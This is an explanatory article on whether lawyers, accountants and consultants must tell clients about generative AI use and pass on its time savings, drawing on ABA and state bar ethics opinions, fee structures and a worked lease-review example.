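# Must Professionals Disclose AI Assistance and Pass Its Efficiency Gains to Clients?

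## How professionals charge and what they owe their clients

Lawyers, accountants and consultants sell work that most of their clients could not do themselves. Many now do part of that work with generative AI, software that produces text or other content in answer to a request. Whether they must tell clients they used it, and whether they must lower the bill when the work takes less time, depends on the profession and, for lawyers in the United States, on the state.

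A company buying a chain of shops might ask its lawyer to read the shops' 40 leases and list every clause that lets a landlord block the sale. By hand, the job takes ten hours. With AI software, which picks out likely clauses in minutes, the lawyer spends two hours checking the output against the leases. The client receives the same list either way, but the lawyer works eight fewer hours, and either the lawyer or the client keeps the fee for those hours. The client may also care that software did the first reading, because the chance of a missed clause is different (perhaps lower) and the leases may have passed through another company's computers.

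### Four kinds of fee

Who gains from the eight hours depends first on how the two sides agreed to set the fee. An hourly fee is the time worked multiplied by an agreed rate. A flat fee is a fixed price for a defined piece of work, however long it takes. Under a contingent fee, the lawyer takes a share of what the client recovers, and usually nothing if the client loses. A value-based fee reflects the professional's skill and what the work is worth to the client. The invented figures below assume a rate of $400 an hour. The contingent fee example uses a small lease dispute because nobody recovers money from a lease review.

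| Fee | What sets the price | Bill for ten hours | Bill for two hours | Who keeps the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | Hours × $400 | $4,000 | $800 | The client |
| Flat | A price agreed for the whole review | $4,000 | $4,000 | The lawyer |
| Contingent | One third of a $12,000 recovery | $4,000 | $4,000 | The lawyer |
| Value-based | Worth to the client, and skill | $4,000 | $4,000, unless the parties agree on less | The lawyer, at least at first |

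In economics, pass-through is the share of a seller's cost savings that reaches the buyer as a lower price. If the eight hours the lawyer saves count as a $3,200 cost saving, pass-through is 100% under the hourly fee and zero under the flat fee. If the client negotiates the flat fee down to $3,200, the client saves $800 and pass-through is 25%.

The hourly fee looks best for the client but gives the lawyer the least reason to save time. A lawyer who starts using the software loses $3,200 on this job unless other paying work fills the eight hours. A comment in the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 1.5 Fees*, the state's version of the standard rule on legal fees, addresses the problem in general terms by warning lawyers not to exploit hourly billing "by using wasteful procedures." A lawyer can also respond by raising the rate. At $600 an hour, the two-hour review costs $1,200, and the client still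 gets most of the saving. Minnesota lawyers must tell the client about any such change.

A flat fee reverses the incentive. A lawyer who finishes in two hours earns $2,000 an hour, while one who needs twenty hours because the leases are badly scanned earns $200. In Minnesota, a client who has paid a flat fee in advance can get money back if the lawyer does not provide the agreed services, but a lawyer who completes the review quickly owes nothing under that provision. The client has a better chance of saving money on the next job, when another firm may quote $2,000.

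Contingent fees show clients the least about how many hours a lawyer worked. Minnesota requires a signed agreement that states the percentage and how expenses are treated, and a closing statement that shows how the lawyer calculated the client's share, but neither document has to record time. The term "value-based" refers more to how a price is set than to its form, and many value-based fees are charged as a flat sum. If AI shortens the work, a lawyer who set a flat fee by estimating ten hours has a weaker case for keeping it than one who set it by what a missed clause would cost the buyer.

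The software also costs money. In Minnesota, lawyers may charge clients for in-house expenses, either at a reasonable amount the client agreed to in advance or at an amount that reasonably reflects the cost. This charge is separate from the fee, so a client may consider one fair and the other unfair.

### Why the client needs protection

The client in the lease example sees a list and an invoice. If the list omits a clause, the client will probably find out only when a landlord objects. The client also cannot tell from an invoice for ten hours whether the reading took ten hours or two. Economists call this kind of service a credence good, meaning that the buyer cannot judge its quality even after paying for it. The seller often also decides how much of it the buyer needs.

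AI makes it harder for clients to judge a bill. An experienced client could once guess roughly how long work on 40 leases should take and query a bill that looked too high. That guess is now of little use to a client who does not know whether the lawyer used AI, or how well it worked on these leases. Some clients are more exposed than others. A large company's own lawyers buy similar work every month and can compare bills, whereas someone going through a divorce has usually never hired a lawyer before.

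The law responds by putting duties on the professional. A lawyer's duty of loyalty is to not put their own interest ahead of the client's in the matter, and the duty of candor is to tell the client what the client needs to know. Both duties matter when AI saves the lawyer hours, because the lawyer has a financial interest in the client not knowing. Accountants' duties are more divided. Their international code directs them to weigh the interests of stakeholders besides the client, and an auditor must stay independent of the company that pays for the audit.

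### The duties of lawyers

The American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organization, publishes the Model Rules of Professional Conduct as a template for states. A Model Rule binds lawyers only in states that adopt it, and states often change the wording. Five of the rules matter most for AI.

Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, which means the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs. In 2012 the ABA amended a comment to the rule so that keeping up to date includes understanding "the benefits and risks associated with relevant technology." Forty states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico have adopted this duty, according to LawNext's *40 States, D.C. and P.R. Have Adopted the Duty of Technology Competence*. A lawyer who gives a client the software's list of lease clauses without checking it has a competence problem, regardless of what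 the client knew or paid.

Model Rule 1.4, reprinted in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for its committee on conduct rules, governs how lawyers communicate with clients. Lawyers must "reasonably consult with the client about the means" of pursuing the client's objectives, keep the client reasonably informed, promptly answer reasonable requests for information, and explain enough for the client to make informed decisions. The rule does not mention software. A client who asks whether the lawyer used AI can cite the duty to answer reasonable requests. If the client does not ask, any duty to disclose depends largely on whether AI is one of the "means" that call for consultation, and opinions differ on that.

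Model Rule 1.6 bars lawyers, with some exceptions, from revealing information about a client's matter without the client's informed consent. Consent is informed when the client agrees after learning the relevant risks, benefits and alternatives. Pasting the leases into a public chatbot may count as revealing them, so some clients have a right to hear about AI use on confidentiality grounds, apart from any question of fees.

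Two more rules govern billing. Model Rule 8.4(c) forbids dishonesty, fraud, deceit and misrepresentation, so a lawyer who works two hours and invoices for ten violates it. A lawyer who charges an agreed flat fee of $4,000 for the same two hours has not lied, so only Model Rule 1.5, which forbids unreasonable fees, could apply to that bill. Rule 1.5 also requires the lawyer to tell a new client the basis or rate of the fee at or near the start of the representation.

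According to Colorado Lawyer's *The 2026 AI-Related Amendments to the Colorado Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026), Colorado is the first American jurisdiction to write AI into its rules of professional conduct. On January 8, 2026, the state's Supreme Court approved a comment that lists communication, reasonable fees and confidentiality among the duties a lawyer's use of AI can involve. The amendments leave lawyers' existing duties unchanged and include no general requirement to disclose AI use and no method for adjusting fees. California may go further with its State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which were open for public comment until August 6, 2026.

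### When a lawyer's fee is reasonable

Most states judge a fee by the same eight factors. In the version that the Minnesota Legislature publishes, they are, in substance:

1. the time and labor the work requires, the novelty and difficulty of the questions, and the skill it takes to do the work properly;
2. the likelihood, if the client can see it, that taking this work will keep the lawyer from taking other work;
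3. what lawyers in the area customarily charge for similar services;
4. the amount at stake and the results;
5. time limits that the client or the circumstances impose;
6. the nature and length of the lawyer's relationship with the client;
7. the lawyer's experience, reputation and ability;
8. whether the fee is fixed or contingent.

The main disagreement about AI arises within the first factor, which lists time alongside difficulty and skill. AI reduces the time but leaves the other two roughly unchanged. Recognizing that an oddly worded clause gives the landlord a veto still takes as much legal knowledge as it did before. The third factor depends on what other lawyers charge. While most firms in town still spend ten hours on such a review, $4,000 remains the customary price. Once most of them use AI and charge less, the same $4,000 starts to look high, even though this lawyer's work hasn't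 changed.

The rule gives the factors no weights. Minnesota's comments add that the list is not exclusive and that some factors will be irrelevant in a given case. The Florida Bar's fee rule is more explicit about time. Hours and customary rates "need not be the sole or controlling factors," and the other factors can justify a fee above or below what those two would produce. Two disciplinary panels could therefore disagree about the same flat fee without either misreading the rule. The rule also sets only an upper limit on fees. Below that limit there may be a wide range of acceptable prices, within which the client has to bargain.

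### The principles for accountants

The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) wrote an international code for accountants, which takes effect through national and professional bodies that adopt it or base their own codes on it. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) applies the code to its members and reproduces the international text in *The Chartered Certified Accountants' Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026).

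The code has five fundamental principles. Integrity means being straightforward and honest. Objectivity means not letting bias, conflicts of interest, undue influence or, as the code now adds, "undue reliance on" technology compromise one's judgment. Professional competence and due care require knowledge, skill and diligent work. Confidentiality protects what the accountant learns through professional and business relationships. Professional behavior means obeying the law, acting in the public interest and avoiding conduct that could discredit the profession.

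Most of this overlaps with the lawyers' rules. The principle of competence and due care also requires accountants, "where appropriate," to make clients aware of the limitations inherent in the work and explain their implications. A client could argue that errors typical of AI are such a limitation, but "where appropriate" leaves the accountant room to disagree. None of the five principles sets a test for prices, as the lawyers' eight factors do.

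### What binds and what only advises

A conduct rule binds lawyers directly once a court with power over them adopts it. The Kansas Supreme Court, for example, adopts the rules as its own in *Kansas Rules of Professional Conduct* (2026) and makes a violation grounds for discipline. According to the introduction to the rules that the Minnesota Legislature publishes, "shall" defines proper conduct for the purposes of discipline, while "may" leaves the choice to the lawyer. Comments such as Colorado's help interpret a rule but do not override its text.

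Disciplining a lawyer does not necessarily repay the client. Under the North Dakota Courts' rules, a violation should not by itself give anyone grounds to sue, though it may be evidence that the lawyer fell below the required standard. A client who wants money back has to bring a contract or malpractice claim, or use a bar program for settling fee disputes where one exists.

An ethics opinion is a professional body's written interpretation of its conduct rules, and is usually only advisory. The State Bar of Wisconsin says its opinions, like those of the ABA and most other states, do not bind courts or disciplinary agencies but carry considerable weight. Wisconsin's disciplinary office takes them into account. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the best-known opinion on lawyers and AI, is also advisory, and it interprets model rules that each state may have altered.

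The Minnesota Supreme Court has considered how far such advice can support punishment. The Minnesota Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board, which oversees lawyer discipline in the state, once warned that lawyers who failed to follow its opinions might face discipline. In 2001, the court found in *In re Admonition Issued in Panel File No. 99-42* that this warning did not give lawyers definitive notice that the opinions were binding. Opinion No. 1 in the board's *Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board Opinions* now cites the case and presents the opinions as guidance that does not bind the court.

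The Supreme Court of Virginia's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), on fees for work done with AI, is a decision of that court, though it is only persuasive in other states. Under the court's rules, an ethics committee drafts an opinion, publishes it for at least 30 days of comment, and sends it to the state bar's governing council, which can pass it on to the court. The committee's opinion binds no tribunal, but one that the court approves "shall become a decision of the Court," under wording that took effect in December 2016.

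A client can enforce a contract term without waiting for a regulator, and the term can be more specific than any rule. A corporate client can use its outside counsel guidelines, the terms it sets for the law firms it hires, to require a firm to ask before using AI on the client's documents or to lower a price when the work gets faster. But a contract cannot excuse a lawyer from the limit on fees. Minnesota forbids a lawyer even to agree to an unreasonable fee, and the Florida Bar's rule ordinarily upholds fee contracts but not clearly excessive ones.

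In most countries, a management consultant needs no license, and no court or regulator enforces a conduct code against the whole trade. General law still forbids fraud, and some consultants join bodies with voluntary codes. Beyond that, a client who wants to be told when a consultant uses AI, or to pay less because of it, needs a contract term that requires it.

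## Rules made before AI for double billing, reused work and temporary lawyers

Lawyers were saving time and handing work to cheaper people long before generative AI. Ethics committees objected when lawyers billed two clients for the same hour or charged twice for the same research, but they disagreed about whether a client had to know that a temporary lawyer did the work. Committees that write about AI today rely heavily on those older opinions, which are fairly firm on hourly bills but conflict on disclosure.

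### Charging only for hours worked

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 93-379, on billing for fees and expenses, on December 6, 1993. By then, law firms' charges had become notorious. According to New York Legal Ethics's *Billing for Computer-Assisted Legal Research*, an article called "Skaddenomics" made a $32 tuna fish sandwich famous. Firms had charged for the ingredients plus a share of the cost of running a kitchen and paying the staff who served the food.

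The committee addressed billing for time before expenses, using examples that the North Carolina State Bar quotes in a later opinion. A lawyer who spends four hours on work for three clients at once "has not earned twelve billable hours." A lawyer who works five hours for one client during a six-hour flight for another has not earned eleven. A lawyer who reuses old research has not earned the original hours again. A lawyer who agreed to bill only for time has to "pass the benefits of these economies on to the client."

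The opinion's most relevant passage for AI, reproduced in a summary by Thomas Spahn, a lawyer at McGuireWoods, concerns work for a single client. A lawyer who bills by the hour and is particularly efficient can still charge only for the hours the work took. The time saved benefits the client and does not give the lawyer an opportunity to bill "phantom hours."

The committee allowed lawyers to propose extra pay for an unusually efficient or successful result, "with full disclosure," but not to obtain it by adding hours to the invoice. In 1996 the D.C. Bar, the lawyers' body for the District of Columbia, criticized a lawyer's bill that combined undisclosed surcharges with hourly fees as "services," because the client would wrongly assume that the agreed billing method had produced the total.

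Hourly clients also bear the risk that a job takes longer than expected. Under Opinion 93-379, the lawyer may bill the extra hours unless the agreement made the estimate a cap. In the lease example, suppose the software produces a muddled list and sorting it out takes fourteen hours at $400 an hour. The client could then owe $5,600, subject to the general limit on unreasonable fees.

Under North Carolina's opinion, what a lawyer may charge for time shared between clients depends on the fee agreement. A lawyer who charges $200 an hour spends one hour at a court session where four clients' cases come up. Billing each client for the full hour, $800 in total, would break the rules. Billing each for a quarter of an hour, or $50, is fine if the clients have consented. The lawyer may also charge each client a flat fee for the appearance, as long as the client agrees and the fee is not clearly excessive.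 Four flat fees could add up to far more than $200 for the same hour. The State Bar of California bars lawyers from charging two clients the full hourly rate for the same period unless the fee agreement discloses the practice.

Like other ABA opinions, 93-379 is advisory, but some authorities have given it more weight. Alabama's Disciplinary Commission incorporated it into the State Bar's *Guidelines for billing by lawyers for professional fees, disbursements, and other expenses* (1994) as a correct statement of the rule for the state's lawyers. The Maryland State Bar Association describes a case in which a court relied on the opinion in disciplining a lawyer who had billed for opening files and preparing time sheets. Billing for hours never worked would be risky even without the opinion, because the binding rule against dishonesty covers it.

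### Research that a lawyer uses twice

The North Carolina State Bar had considered reused research in an earlier opinion, RPC 190. A firm had researched a question for Client A, who paid for the work. Client B needed the same answer in an unrelated case and had agreed to pay by the hour. The Bar concluded that billing B for the original hours would be dishonest. The firm could bill B for the time it took to adapt the research. It could also charge for the value of the earlier work if B had expressly agreed to a reasonable fee not based on hours. The Alaska Bar Association also bars lawyers from billing a second client for the full hours originally spent on reused research.

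In April 2024 the D.C. Bar applied this reasoning to AI in Opinion 388, *Attorneys’ Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Client Matters*. Its example is a lawyer who writes a detailed research memo for one client, at considerable expense, shortly before a second client asks the same question. If the second client's fee depends only on time, the lawyer must charge that client a fraction of the price, even if the lawyer thinks this is unfair because the research is equally valuable. The D.C. Bar treats time saved with AI the same way, however good the output. Thomson Reuters notes that the ABA also relied on Opinion 93-379 when it addressed AI in Formal Opinion 512.

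The comparison is imperfect because a client has already paid for the old memo, and charging its hours again would pay the lawyer twice for the same work. Nobody worked the eight hours that AI saves on the leases, so no client has paid for them. The lawyer may also have spent money on the software and unpaid weeks learning to use it. In *The Alternative Billing Diner*, Ullrick (2000) argued that Opinion 93-379 was poorly suited to technological efficiency and proposed a different way of billing.

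That objection does not justify a padded hourly bill, because double payment was only part of the problem. North Carolina relied on the promise implicit in an hourly agreement that the lawyer will bill only for hours worked. A lawyer who works two hours and bills ten breaks that promise, whether a reused memo or AI saved the other eight. The objection better supports negotiating a different kind of fee.

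The memo comparison also suggests that a lawyer may still bill for the time spent checking AI output against the original documents, just as for the time spent adapting an old memo. The D.C. Bar warned that checking may at some point cost more than the software saves.

### When a client had to hear about a temporary lawyer

Firms hire temporary lawyers, also called contract lawyers, for a single project or a limited period, often through an agency. In Formal Opinion 88-356 (1988), the ABA's committee required client consent when such a lawyer would do independent work "without the close supervision" of the firm's own lawyers, according to a summary by McGuireWoods. If the firm closely supervised the temporary lawyer, it ordinarily did not have to tell the client. The committee reasoned that clients who hire a firm accept that its staff will see their information, and that a closely supervised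 temporary lawyer is practically an employee.

Several authorities rejected that distinction. The Kentucky Supreme Court recommended in 1989 that firms tell clients, so that clients could decide intelligently whether to consent. The New Hampshire Bar Association's *Ethics Committee Formal Opinion #1995/96‑3* (1995) calls for "full and adequate disclosure" to existing and prospective clients.

The D.C. Bar took a middle position in Opinion 284 (1998), *Advising and Billing Clients for Temporary Lawyers*. A lawyer must tell the client and obtain consent when using a temporary lawyer is likely to matter to the client's case or affect what the client can reasonably expect. For example, a case may last longer than the temporary lawyer's job, leaving the client to pay for someone else to learn it. A client may have chosen the firm for particular lawyers' expertise, or asked for a regular team.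 A client may also want to know that the temporary lawyer recently worked for a firm that represents its adversaries.

In other situations the client has no such interest. The D.C. Bar saw no need to disclose that a lawyer was temporary if the lawyer would write a single memo and finish it before leaving. It also saw no need for disclosure when the work takes little judgment, such as summarizing transcripts of sworn testimony, even if the temporary lawyer is not closely supervised.

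Other bars put the weight elsewhere:

- **Florida:** An opinion on agency lawyers that appears in the Jacksonville Daily Record's *Legal Opinion* makes disclosure depend on whether the client would consider the information material.
- **New York:** The New York State Bar Association's *Opinion 715* looks at whether the contract lawyer will receive the client's confidences, how involved that lawyer will be and how significant the work is.
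- **California:** A lawyer who sends a contract lawyer to a court appearance must tell the client if this is a "significant development," and must address the practice in the written fee agreement, according to Ezel's *State Bar of California COPRAC Formal Opinion 2004-165*, a summary of the state bar committee's opinion.
- **Illinois:** The D.C. Bar counted Illinois among the strict states because of a 1993 opinion. The Illinois State Bar Association's Opinion 98-02, however, requires no disclosure for an hourly temporary lawyer under close supervision.

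These tests can produce different results on the same facts. If a supervised contract lawyer writes one minor memo without seeing any confidential information, New Hampshire requires disclosure to the client, but New York and the District of Columbia probably do not.

The American Bar Association's (ABA) older reasoning was harder to apply to outsourcing, because a firm can discipline or dismiss a temporary lawyer in its own office but rarely has that control over an outside company's staff. The ABA's *Lawyer’s Obligations When Outsourcing Legal and Nonlegal Support Services* (Formal Opinion 08-451, 2008) covered arrangements ranging from a local photocopy shop to foreign lawyers who draft patent applications. Because firms had less control, it required the client's informed consent before a firm reveals confidential information in a typical outsourcing relationship. It also advised firms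 to check references, investigate the provider's security and sign confidentiality agreements.

The Virginia State Bar's *Revisions to LEO 1850* (2021) draws a similar line. A firm that sends research and brief writing to an outside "think tank" and uses the result in its own work is outsourcing. A lawyer whom the firm regularly hires, directly supervises and gives full access to client information is associated with the firm, so the outsourcing concerns do not arise. Full access lessens the concern because it is a sign that the lawyer belongs to the firm.

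The ABA later added guidance on outsourcing to the comments on the Model Rules but did not change the rules themselves, as ABA Journal reported in *Changes to Model Ethics Rules Clarify Lawyers' Obligations When Using Outsourcing*. A comment on competence, which the Faculty of Federal Advocates reprints, advises lawyers to "ordinarily obtain informed consent" before hiring lawyers from outside the firm. The comment refers to "other lawyers," so it does not directly cover software.

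### Why it matters whether a charge is a fee or an expense

Opinion 93-379 also limits what lawyers may earn on expenses. The Alabama State Bar (2005) describes the opinion's three groups as general overhead, payments to outsiders and services that the firm provides in-house. Unless the client has agreed otherwise, the limits are:

- **General overhead:** The lawyer may not add a separate charge for the general cost of running an office, whether the professional fee is hourly, flat or contingent.
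- **Payments to outsiders:** A firm that pays an economist $200 an hour to testify may not bill the client $250. It must also pass on any discount. The same limit applies to computerized legal research, unless the firm has additional costs of its own.
- **In-house services:** The firm may charge its direct cost plus a reasonable share of closely related overhead, such as the wages of the person who runs the photocopier.

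A firm can bill a contract lawyer's work as either a fee or an expense. The ABA's committee concluded in Formal Opinion 00-420 (2000) that the choice "does not seem to be a matter of ethics," according to Ezel's *ABA Formal Opinion 00-420*. It can still make a large difference to the client's bill. Suppose the lawyer with the 40 leases hires a contract lawyer for eight hours at $60 an hour, or $480 in total. If the firm bills the work as legal services at $150 an hour, the client pays $1,200 and the firm keeps $720 before overhead. If the firm bills it as an expense, the client pays $480 plus directly associated costs, unless the firm and client have agreed on more.

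A firm may add a surcharge when it bills for a contract lawyer's work, as long as the total fee is reasonable. Under Opinion 00-420, the firm doesn't have to disclose the surcharge if it supervises the contract lawyer or adopts the work as its own. Some state bars and courts, however, require lawyers to disclose both the hiring and the surcharge (Spahn, 2000). The staffing company Montage Legal reports in *Can A Law Firm Add a Surcharge To a Contract Attorney's Rate?* that California courts have treated what a firm pays a contract lawyer as irrelevant to whether the firm's fee is unconscionable.

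The committee defends the markup by arguing that firms have always earned a profit on their employees. A client who pays $300 for an hour of a junior lawyer's time does not expect to see that lawyer's salary. In *Oliver v. BD. OF GOV., KY. BAR ASS'N* (Justia), the Kentucky Supreme Court quotes the ABA's 1988 opinion, which similarly allows the client's fee to include overhead and profit beyond what the firm pays the temporary lawyer and the agency. Billing an item as an expense, by contrast, suggests to the client that the firm is only recovering what it spent.

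A July 2025 column from the law firm Stinson raises an objection to applying these limits to AI tools. Rule 1.5 requires reasonable charges, and one could argue that the committee itself added the cost-only limit on individual items, which may discourage innovation. The rule's wording gives this argument some support, since Illinois's version, as quoted in the Illinois State Bar Association's *Be Reasonable, People! AI’s Impact on Legal Fees* (2025), forbids "an unreasonable amount for expenses" and does not mention cost. But the limit also protects clients from being misled, and a firm can still profit from its software if the client agrees in advance.

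### Colleague, contractor or database

None of the older opinions was written for generative AI, so a committee applying them must first decide what AI resembles. Each comparison has its own default rules on disclosure and price.

| AI is most like | Does the client have to know? | What may the lawyer charge? |
|---|---|---|
| A junior colleague | Usually not, if a lawyer supervises the work closely | A fee for the colleague's hours, with a profit |
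| An outside contractor | Yes, before the contractor receives confidential information; otherwise, often when it is material | A reasonable fee with a profit, or an expense at cost |
| A research database | Usually not, unless the lawyer bills for it separately | An expense at cost, or nothing extra if it is overhead |

Comparing AI to a junior colleague works well for supervision. Opinion 388 quotes a professor's description of a chatbot as an "eager-to-please intern who sometimes lies to you," and a lawyer who checks an intern's work should certainly check a chatbot's. The comparison works badly for billing, because a junior lawyer may spend eight hours on a task that could take the software only minutes. The State Bar of New Mexico's *Advisory Opinion 1990-4* (1990) prohibits lawyers from including a nonlawyer's work in their own billed time without disclosing it, and recording the software's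 work as personal time would be at least as hard to justify. Under Opinion 388, a lawyer also needs a prior agreement to charge separately for the perceived value of the AI's work.

The contractor comparison is strongest on confidentiality. The D.C. Bar treats a company that can see what a lawyer types into its AI product as one of the outsiders whose handling of client secrets the lawyer must take reasonable care to control. Whether the client must consent should then depend on the product. The confidentiality risk is direct with a public chatbot that keeps the leases and learns from them, much smaller with a service that retains nothing, and may not exist with software on the firm's own computers. Opinion 08-451 is an imprecise guide here because it counts a vendor that maintains a firm's computer system as outsourcing, so a literal reading could require consent for ordinary technology.

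Treating AI as a contractor would help the lawyer most on price. A firm that can pay $480 for contract work and include it in a $1,200 fee might claim the same freedom with software that costs $90. Opinion 00-420 offers some support for this if the fee is flat and the total is reasonable. If the fee is hourly, the firm has no contractor's hours to mark up. It can bill the lawyer's two hours and, if the client has agreed to pay expenses, the $90.

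Lawyers who treat AI as a database can get into serious trouble. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer who thought ChatGPT was a "super search engine" filed a brief citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented. The court imposed a $5,000 fine and ordered the lawyers to notify their client in writing. The D.C. Bar used the case to explain why generative AI is not a search engine, but it was describing the products of early 2024 and expected improvements to make some of its concerns outdated. It already accepted that lawyers might need much less diligence for products that rely on proven, current databases. Comparing those products to a database is more reasonable, at least when the lawyer opens and reads the sources.

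The test in Opinion 284 may be more useful than any of the three labels, because it depends on what the client would care about. Applying it to software is a stretch, since the D.C. Bar limited the opinion to temporary lawyers and noted that nonlawyers might raise different considerations. In the lease example, the test would distinguish two ways of working that look identical on an invoice. A lawyer who uses the AI list as a guide and still reads all 40 leases has made the judgment the client is paying for, and the client has little reason to care about the software. If the lawyer checks only the clauses the software found, nobody has looked for the ones it missed. A buyer whose deal depends on those clauses could reasonably consider that omission material.

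## When a lawyer must tell the client about AI

Under Formal Opinion 512, which the ABA's ethics committee issued in July 2024, lawyers must tell clients about some uses of generative AI but not all. What they must disclose depends mostly on where the client's information goes and how much the lawyer relies on the output.

### Six situations that call for disclosure

The committee began with Model Rule 1.4, under which lawyers consult clients about the means of pursuing their objectives. It said that nobody could list every case in which a client must know about AI, but it identified six:

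1. The client asks how the lawyer did the work, or whether AI played a part in it.
2. The engagement agreement or the client's outside counsel guidelines require disclosure.
3. The lawyer wants to put information about the client's matter into a self-learning tool. The client must also consent in advance.
4. The use of AI is relevant to the basis of the fee or to whether the fee is reasonable.
5. The output will influence a significant decision. The committee's examples are lawyers who rely on AI to predict how a lawsuit will end or to help select a jury.
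6. The client hired the lawyer for that lawyer's own skill and judgment, so that using AI without the client's knowledge would break the agreement or defeat the client's reasonable expectations.

Clients can bring about the first two situations themselves, but those who do not know to ask about AI depend on the lawyer to recognize the other four.

The committee included significant decisions because a client would want to know whether the lawyer is exercising independent judgment or deferring to software. In the lease example, the buyer will rely partly on the list to decide whether to go ahead with the purchase, so a lawyer who checked only the clauses that the software found should probably say so. One missed veto could stop the purchase, which weakens the objection that finding clauses is clerical work, unlike predicting a verdict.

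For cases outside the six, the committee listed considerations such as how important the tool is to the task, how important the task is to the representation, and how much knowing about the AI would change the client's confidence in the work. Read literally, the last could require a lawyer to disclose almost any use of AI to a client who distrusts it. The committee did not say how to weigh the considerations, so careful lawyers will sometimes disagree about whether to disclose.

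The committee did say that disclosure may be unnecessary, depending on the circumstances. In its clearest example, a lawyer who uses AI to generate ideas, without entering any information about the client's matter, does not need the client's permission. The lawyer could, for instance, ask a chatbot for the usual ways a lease can restrict a sale. But asking about the purchase of a 40-shop bakery chain in Ohio might require permission, because the question could identify the buyer. According to NWSidebar's *New Alaska Ethics Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an Alaska opinion raises this risk, since research prompts can create a confidentiality problem when the tool collects them to learn from.

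### Consent before client information goes into a tool

Model Rule 1.6 protects all information relating to the representation, not only secrets. Before entering any of it into an AI tool, a lawyer must assess the risk that unauthorized people will see it. The committee requires the client's informed consent if the tool is self-learning. *Opinion 705*, which the Texas ethics committee issued in February 2025, describes a self-learning program as one that stores what users enter and uses it to refine later answers. One client's information could therefore appear in an answer to another user.

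An AI tool that learns from client information could expose it even if only the firm uses the tool. A lawyer at the firm working for a rival bidder might receive an answer that draws on the buyer's leases and use it without knowing where it came from. Firms often set up an ethical wall to keep one client's information from colleagues who shouldn't have it, but a shared tool that learns could pass that information to them.

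For consent to be informed, the ABA's committee expects the lawyer to explain:

- why, in the lawyer's best judgment, the tool is worth using, and how it will benefit the client;
- what kinds of client information the tool will receive;
- how likely it is that later users will gain access to that information, and how they could use it against the client.

Informed consent also requires the lawyer to describe reasonable alternatives. The Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion 2025-XXX* (2025), a draft that became Opinion 2025-205, specifies alternatives that would not risk revealing the client's information. It also lists the possible loss of valuable intellectual property rights among the risks to disclose.

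In the lease example, the lawyer might explain that the software will save about eight hours but will receive all 40 leases, including the rents. The provider may keep them, and a landlord or a competing buyer who uses the same product might learn something from them. The lawyer could instead read the leases by hand or pay for a product that doesn't keep them.

A line in an engagement letter saying that the firm "may use AI tools" does not tell clients what they need to know to give informed consent. Clients usually sign the letter before the lawyer has chosen a tool or seen the documents, so the lawyer often can't describe the risk yet. The ABA's committee therefore concluded that general, standard wording is not enough where the client has to consent. It still considered the engagement agreement a logical place to tell clients about AI and record their instructions. The Illinois ARDC, which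 regulates the state's lawyers, offers firms a sample notice of AI practices for engagement papers or websites, and agrees that any required client consent must be informed.

One passage in Opinion 512 seems to go much further. The section on communication says that clients must be informed and must consent if the lawyer proposes to put information relating to the representation into "the GAI [generative AI] tool." Taken literally, this sentence would require consent before a lawyer uploads a single lease to a secure product that keeps nothing, because it is not limited to self-learning tools.

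The narrower reading is more convincing. The sentence refers back to the confidentiality section, where the committee required consent because self-learning tools might reveal information they have absorbed. That section also has lawyers weigh the risk according to the client, the matter, the task and the tool, which would have little purpose if every tool required consent. Still, careful readers have understood the opinion more broadly. The Texas committee described the ABA as suggesting that lawyers obtain informed consent "before using these tools," without mentioning how the tools handle data. Because the passage is unclear, a cautious lawyer may prefer to ask for consent.

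AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, make the question harder. The committee wrote about lawyers who choose to enter information into an AI tool. *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* (Mohebbi and Brewer, 2026), submitted to the State Bar of California's board, contains proposed guidance that warns of agents with continuous access to a firm's email and client files. A lawyer who uses such an agent makes that choice when setting up access, perhaps months before a particular client's documents arrive.

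### How much checking competence demands

Under Opinion 512, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, but they do not have to become AI experts. They also have to check its output, and how much they check depends on the tool and the task. In the committee's example, which is close to the lease review, a lawyer who uses AI to summarize many long contracts does not necessarily have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. A tool built for legal work may also need less checking, especially if the lawyer has used it successfully before.

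A small test can easily miss the software's errors. At 40 leases in ten hours, a lawyer spends 15 minutes on each and can test the software on eight in two hours. Suppose the software misses a clause in one lease out of 20. The chance of no mistakes in those eight is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The lawyer would then probably conclude that the software works, and on average 1.6 of the other 32 leases would contain a missed clause. A firm that had tested the same product on 60 similar leases over several jobs would have about a 5% chance of seeing no error. The committee's example is therefore safer for a firm with a long record of testing than for a lawyer trying a product for the first time.

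This kind of sampling may satisfy a lawyer's duty of competence if the sample is large enough. The lawyer's duty to communicate is separate, and the lawyer may still have to tell the client that nobody read the remaining leases, because a buyer who knew might pay for a full reading.

Some authorities have asked for more checking. The Texas committee wants lawyers always to verify the accuracy of "any responses" from a generative AI tool, which, read strictly, rules out checking only a sample. California considered a similar standard, as LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) reported. After public comment, the State Bar of California revised the draft, which now calls for professional judgment about all aspects of AI use and keeps an explicit duty to verify the legal authorities a lawyer cites. This is closer to the ABA's position. Checking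 all the software's output would be safest, but for a lease review it could use up most of the time saved.

A lawyer who refuses to use AI might also fall short of the duty of competence. The ABA's committee thought it conceivable that lawyers will eventually have to use AI for some tasks, once the tools are common enough to shape what people expect of a competent lawyer. It compared AI to email and electronic documents, without which a lawyer would now struggle to practice. In early 2025, the Texas committee concluded that the state's competence rule "almost certainly does not require" generative AI for any particular purpose, but it warned lawyers not to unnecessarily avoid technology that could save clients significant time and money.

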